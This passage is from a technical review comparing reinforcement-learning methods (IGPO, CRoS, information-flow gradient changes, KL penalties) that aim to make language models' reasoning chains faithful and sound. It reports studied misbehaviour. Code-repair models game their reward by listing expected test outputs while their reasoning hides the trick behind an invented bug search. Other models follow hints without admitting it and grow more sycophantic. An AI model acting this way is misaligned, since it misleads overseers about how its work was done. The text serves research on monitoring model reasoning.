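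Their training method, IGPO, combines these predictions with a small penalty for length. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one a standard deviation shorter than average and the other a standard deviation longer. With the published settings, their rewards are about 0.96 and 0.89, so their advantages are +0.07 and −0.07. IGPO shields important steps from the negative advantage and, in the larger model, halves the positive advantage of the other steps. A step that appears in both solutions receives the following credit.

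| Type of step | Shorter solution | Longer solution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step, uniform credit | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Important step, IGPO | +0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Unimportant step, IGPO | +0.035 | −0.07 | −0.035 |

IGPO thus discourages a step it labels unimportant, even when every correct solution contains it. If the predictor mislabels a routine but necessary calculation, training pushes the model to leave it out. Failed solutions still receive uniform credit, so the model loses reward if the omission starts to cause wrong answers, but not if it can do the calculation without writing it down.

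A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 69.4% to 73.9%, while its responses shrank by 62%, from 6,557 tokens to 2,491. A method with the same form of length penalty but no step credit reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens, so the step credit seems to have mainly shortened the responses.

Unlike most studies of shorter reasoning, this one also scored the steps. A grading model rated IGPO's chains less redundant than those of AttnPO, a rival method that selects steps by attention, on all six benchmarks, and more valid on most of them. But Li, Bai and colleagues did not report these scores for the model before training, so the comparison does not show whether shortening the chains made the steps more or less valid.

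The researchers print two shortened chains, both easy to follow because a reader can find the source of every figure. In one, the model finds the volume of the smallest cube from which a sphere of radius 3 can be cut. It reasons that the sphere touches the centre of each face, so the cube's side equals the diameter, 6, and the volume is 216. This takes 162 tokens, compared with 401 for AttnPO, which repeats the same argument several times. In the other, the model solves a pair of logarithm equations by setting k = log_y(x), deriving x = 10k and y = 5/(2k), and multiplying them to get 25. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate IGPO's strengths, and both solutions are short enough that few steps could be missing without a reader noticing.

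The shorter chains also omit most of the checking. Labels taken only from correct solutions may undervalue checks, because a check that finds no error rarely changes the answer. The same check could determine whether the answer is right in a solution that contains an error.

### Scrambling the steps

Another way to constrain uncredited steps is to reward the model when its answer depends on the chain. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, test this dependence by putting the steps in a different order. They split a correct solution into lines, create two scrambled versions and calculate:

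F = ℓ(answer | original order) − average of ℓ(answer | scrambled order)

Here ℓ is again the answer's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.1 with the original order and −0.5 and −0.9 with the two scrambled orders, F is 0.6. Each scrambled version must differ substantially from the original, so in a five-line solution at least four of the ten pairs of lines must be out of order. CRoS ranks the correct solutions to each problem by F and adds a bonus or penalty to the outcome reward according to rank. Wrong answers get no bonus, so a chain cannot get one by depending strongly on bad reasoning.

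Order matters most when later steps use earlier results, so F is loosely related to coherence. But F may be small even for a sound solution. If the last line of the sum-of-cubes solution reads "8,000 − 5,460 = 2,540", the answer is still visible after scrambling. F is also calculated with a frozen copy of the starting model, so it reflects how that copy processes the chain, not how the trained model produced its answer.

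The main alternative is to reward the model when cutting the chain short changes its answer. This can favor a last-step guess over a clear derivation, because a good derivation makes the answer predictable before the end. Suppose the probability of the final answer rises through 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.0 over the five steps of a clear derivation. If the score is the average gap between these probabilities and the last one, the derivation scores 0.42. A chain with nothing useful before a guess in the last step might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and would score 0.72.

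Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. "Early answering" rewards a change in the answer when the reasoning chain is cut short. "Causal importance" rewards a change in the answer's probability. By this second measure, reliance on the chain had earlier fallen under outcome rewards. The third column is the published rate of right answers with sound reasoning divided by the rate of right answers, for single attempts.

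| Reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Right answers with sound reasoning | Mean chain length | Admits influence of hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.0% | 42.5% | – | 20.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% | 42.5% | 1,890 tokens | 18.8% |
| Outcome and early answering | 34.2% | 48.2% | 350 tokens | 4.8% |
| Outcome and causal importance | 34.2% | 42.1% | 316 tokens | 10.7% |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% | 42.4% | 1,762 tokens | 34.0% |

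The rewards based on cutting the chain produced the behaviour the calculation predicts. The answer was explicitly derived in 27% of chains trained with early answering and 30% of those trained with causal importance, compared with 74% with CRoS. However, the original work on causal importance obtained clearer chains from the same reward. The models and training puzzles differed, and the less favourable result comes from the developers of a competing method. A third reward, which inserts mistakes into the chain and checks whether the answer changes, discouraged self-correction. Words such as "wait" or "actually" appeared in 12% of chains trained with it, compared with 18% under outcome rewards.

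CRoS raised accuracy, but its effect on sound reasoning is less clear. It beat outcome rewards on CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if its reasoning is sound. But the share of right answers that had sound reasoning stayed at about 42%, so for single attempts the improvement came from more right answers, not better reasoning. Early answering had the highest share, perhaps because a judge finds fewer faults in a chain that makes fewer claims. In repeated attempts at the new puzzles, CRoS was 1.6 points more accurate than outcome rewards, compared with five points in the table.

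The largest gain was in admitting hints. When a hint in the question changed the model's answer after CRoS training, the model acknowledged it in 34.0% of cases. But it also gave in to hints more often, with a sycophancy score of 0.218, compared with 0.139 under outcome rewards and 0.106 before training. So although the model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, it probably also followed more hints without acknowledging them. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers changed by a hint, this happened in roughly 14% of cases after CRoS, 11% after outcome rewards and 8% before training. The model also became less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that greater reliance on the chain may cause these problems, because the model carries whatever it wrote there into its answer.

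### Controlling where the update flows

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward and its uniform credit unchanged and alter the parameter update. They want information to pass from the question to the answer through the chain, without a shortcut that bypasses it. In their terms, a chain is complete if the question tells us nothing more about the answer once we know the chain:

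I(question; answer | chain) ≈ 0

They tried four changes to GRPO:

- One stops the answer's tokens from attending directly to the question during the update.
- Another keeps that connection but prevents the update from strengthening it.
- A third lets only the positions in the chain contribute to changes in the parameters.
- The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the question during the update, which makes shortcuts from it less reliable.

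The third change, CoT Gradient, is a kind of sparse credit. It excludes the question and answer positions from direct learning but includes every step of the chain, so it does not separate decisive steps from routine ones.

In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hint without mentioning it. All four changes made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong.

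In a second experiment, models repaired faulty computer programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to pass by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. With every method, nearly all solutions passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the trick and described a plausible search for bugs instead. CoT Gradient and two of the other changes made the trick visible in the chain, but blocking only the update through the direct connection did not.

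The effect also carried over to unfamiliar hints. After a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CoT Gradient on mathematics problems without hints, the hint appeared in its reasoning in around 90% of the cases where it followed a wrong one. Ordinary training made such mentions rarer. The model followed wrong hints about equally often after either method, and its accuracy on problems without hints was similar.

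These methods therefore improve faithfulness without making the reasoning sound. A chain that openly lists the expected outputs reflects how the model produced its program, but the program is still wrong. The methods also constrain how the answer depends on the chain, but not how the steps depend on each other. If step 4 states 5,460 without deriving it and step 5 subtracts it from 8,000, the answer depends on the chain as intended, so the methods do not penalize the missing multiplication.

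### A faithfulness reward with no measurable benefit

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning chain can fail to make it rely on the chain more. Their 8-billion-parameter model followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

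A control test shows why the bonus was a poor guide. Before this training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the expected format, which pushed the model towards speaking almost every time. The 12.6 percentage point difference is a better measure of how much the first half's content mattered.

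By that measure, the bonus brought no improvement over the starting model. Three training runs with the bonus gave differences of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, and three that rewarded only correct decisions gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. The average was higher with the bonus, but results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, so Mendi and Bent do not treat the higher average as a real effect. The decisions did not measurably improve either. The experiment used a two-way choice and small training runs, so the bonus could still work on mathematics. But the experiment shows that a reward for dependence needs a control for format. CRoS partly avoids this problem by keeping every line, although scrambling can also make the text look unfamiliar.

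The same study also examined what happens to reasoning when only the decision receives credit. In one version, the model learned to output a decision with no reasoning. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and staying silent, reached 0.620. When asked to reason first, this trained model scored only 0.367, well below the original model's 0.536 with reasoning. In another version, the model's own reasoning stayed in the training text, but only the decision received credit. The model still wrote reasoning in about 99% of cases. Its scores fell when the training data contained too many moments to speak, mainly because it began to speak too readily. Keeping the reasoning in the training text thus preserved the habit of writing it, but the study did not score the uncredited steps for coherence.

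### Staying close to the starting model

The most general constraint is a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model's probabilities, π, and the original ones, π₀. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With separate probabilities for each complete solution y, setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible policy:

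π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / C

R(y) is the reward, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. All correct answers have R = 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. This makes correct answers more likely overall without changing their relative probabilities.

The model in the earlier example derives 5,460 in 30% of its attempts and states it without derivation in 40%. With β = 0.1, the best policy succeeds almost every time, and about 43% of its solutions include the derivation while 57% do not, which preserves the original ratio of three to four. Without a penalty, the share of solutions with no derivation would have grown. The penalty thus protects against drift in the reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged, which an outcome reward cannot do.

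For the same reason, it cannot improve poor steps. If nine in ten of the starting model's right answers rest on flawed reasoning, nine in ten still do under the best policy. Sound reasoning becomes more common only if it receives more reward, and the penalty then limits the increase. In the example, raising the derived version from 43% to 90% of solutions would add about 0.49 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that lowers the objective as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy would, so a separate reward for deriving the product would have to offset at least that much.

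The protection is also weak when β is small. In the two-step model, training on the decisive step reduced the uncredited step's probability of being right from 0.950 to 0.854, a KL divergence of about 0.066. With β = 0.001, the value that Jia, Benton and Easley used for mathematics, the penalty is less than 0.0001 of a reward, far too little to prevent drift that accompanies a real gain in accuracy. They used no KL penalty in their other two tasks, and Li, Bai and colleagues turned it off when training with IGPO.

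A stronger penalty would protect routine steps but also slow the changes that improve accuracy. Applying the penalty only to uncredited steps could avoid this conflict. At each of these steps, the training program would compare the trained and original models after the same preceding text. The model could then still learn to choose the identity in step 2 while staying close to its original way of multiplying in step 4. This would work best when the starting model already handles routine steps well, as in the experiments where an original model completed most of a solution after a trained one had supplied the important tokens. If the starting model tends to skip derivations, it first needs better examples to imitate, such as the 64 explanations that made chains clearer in the puzzle experiments.
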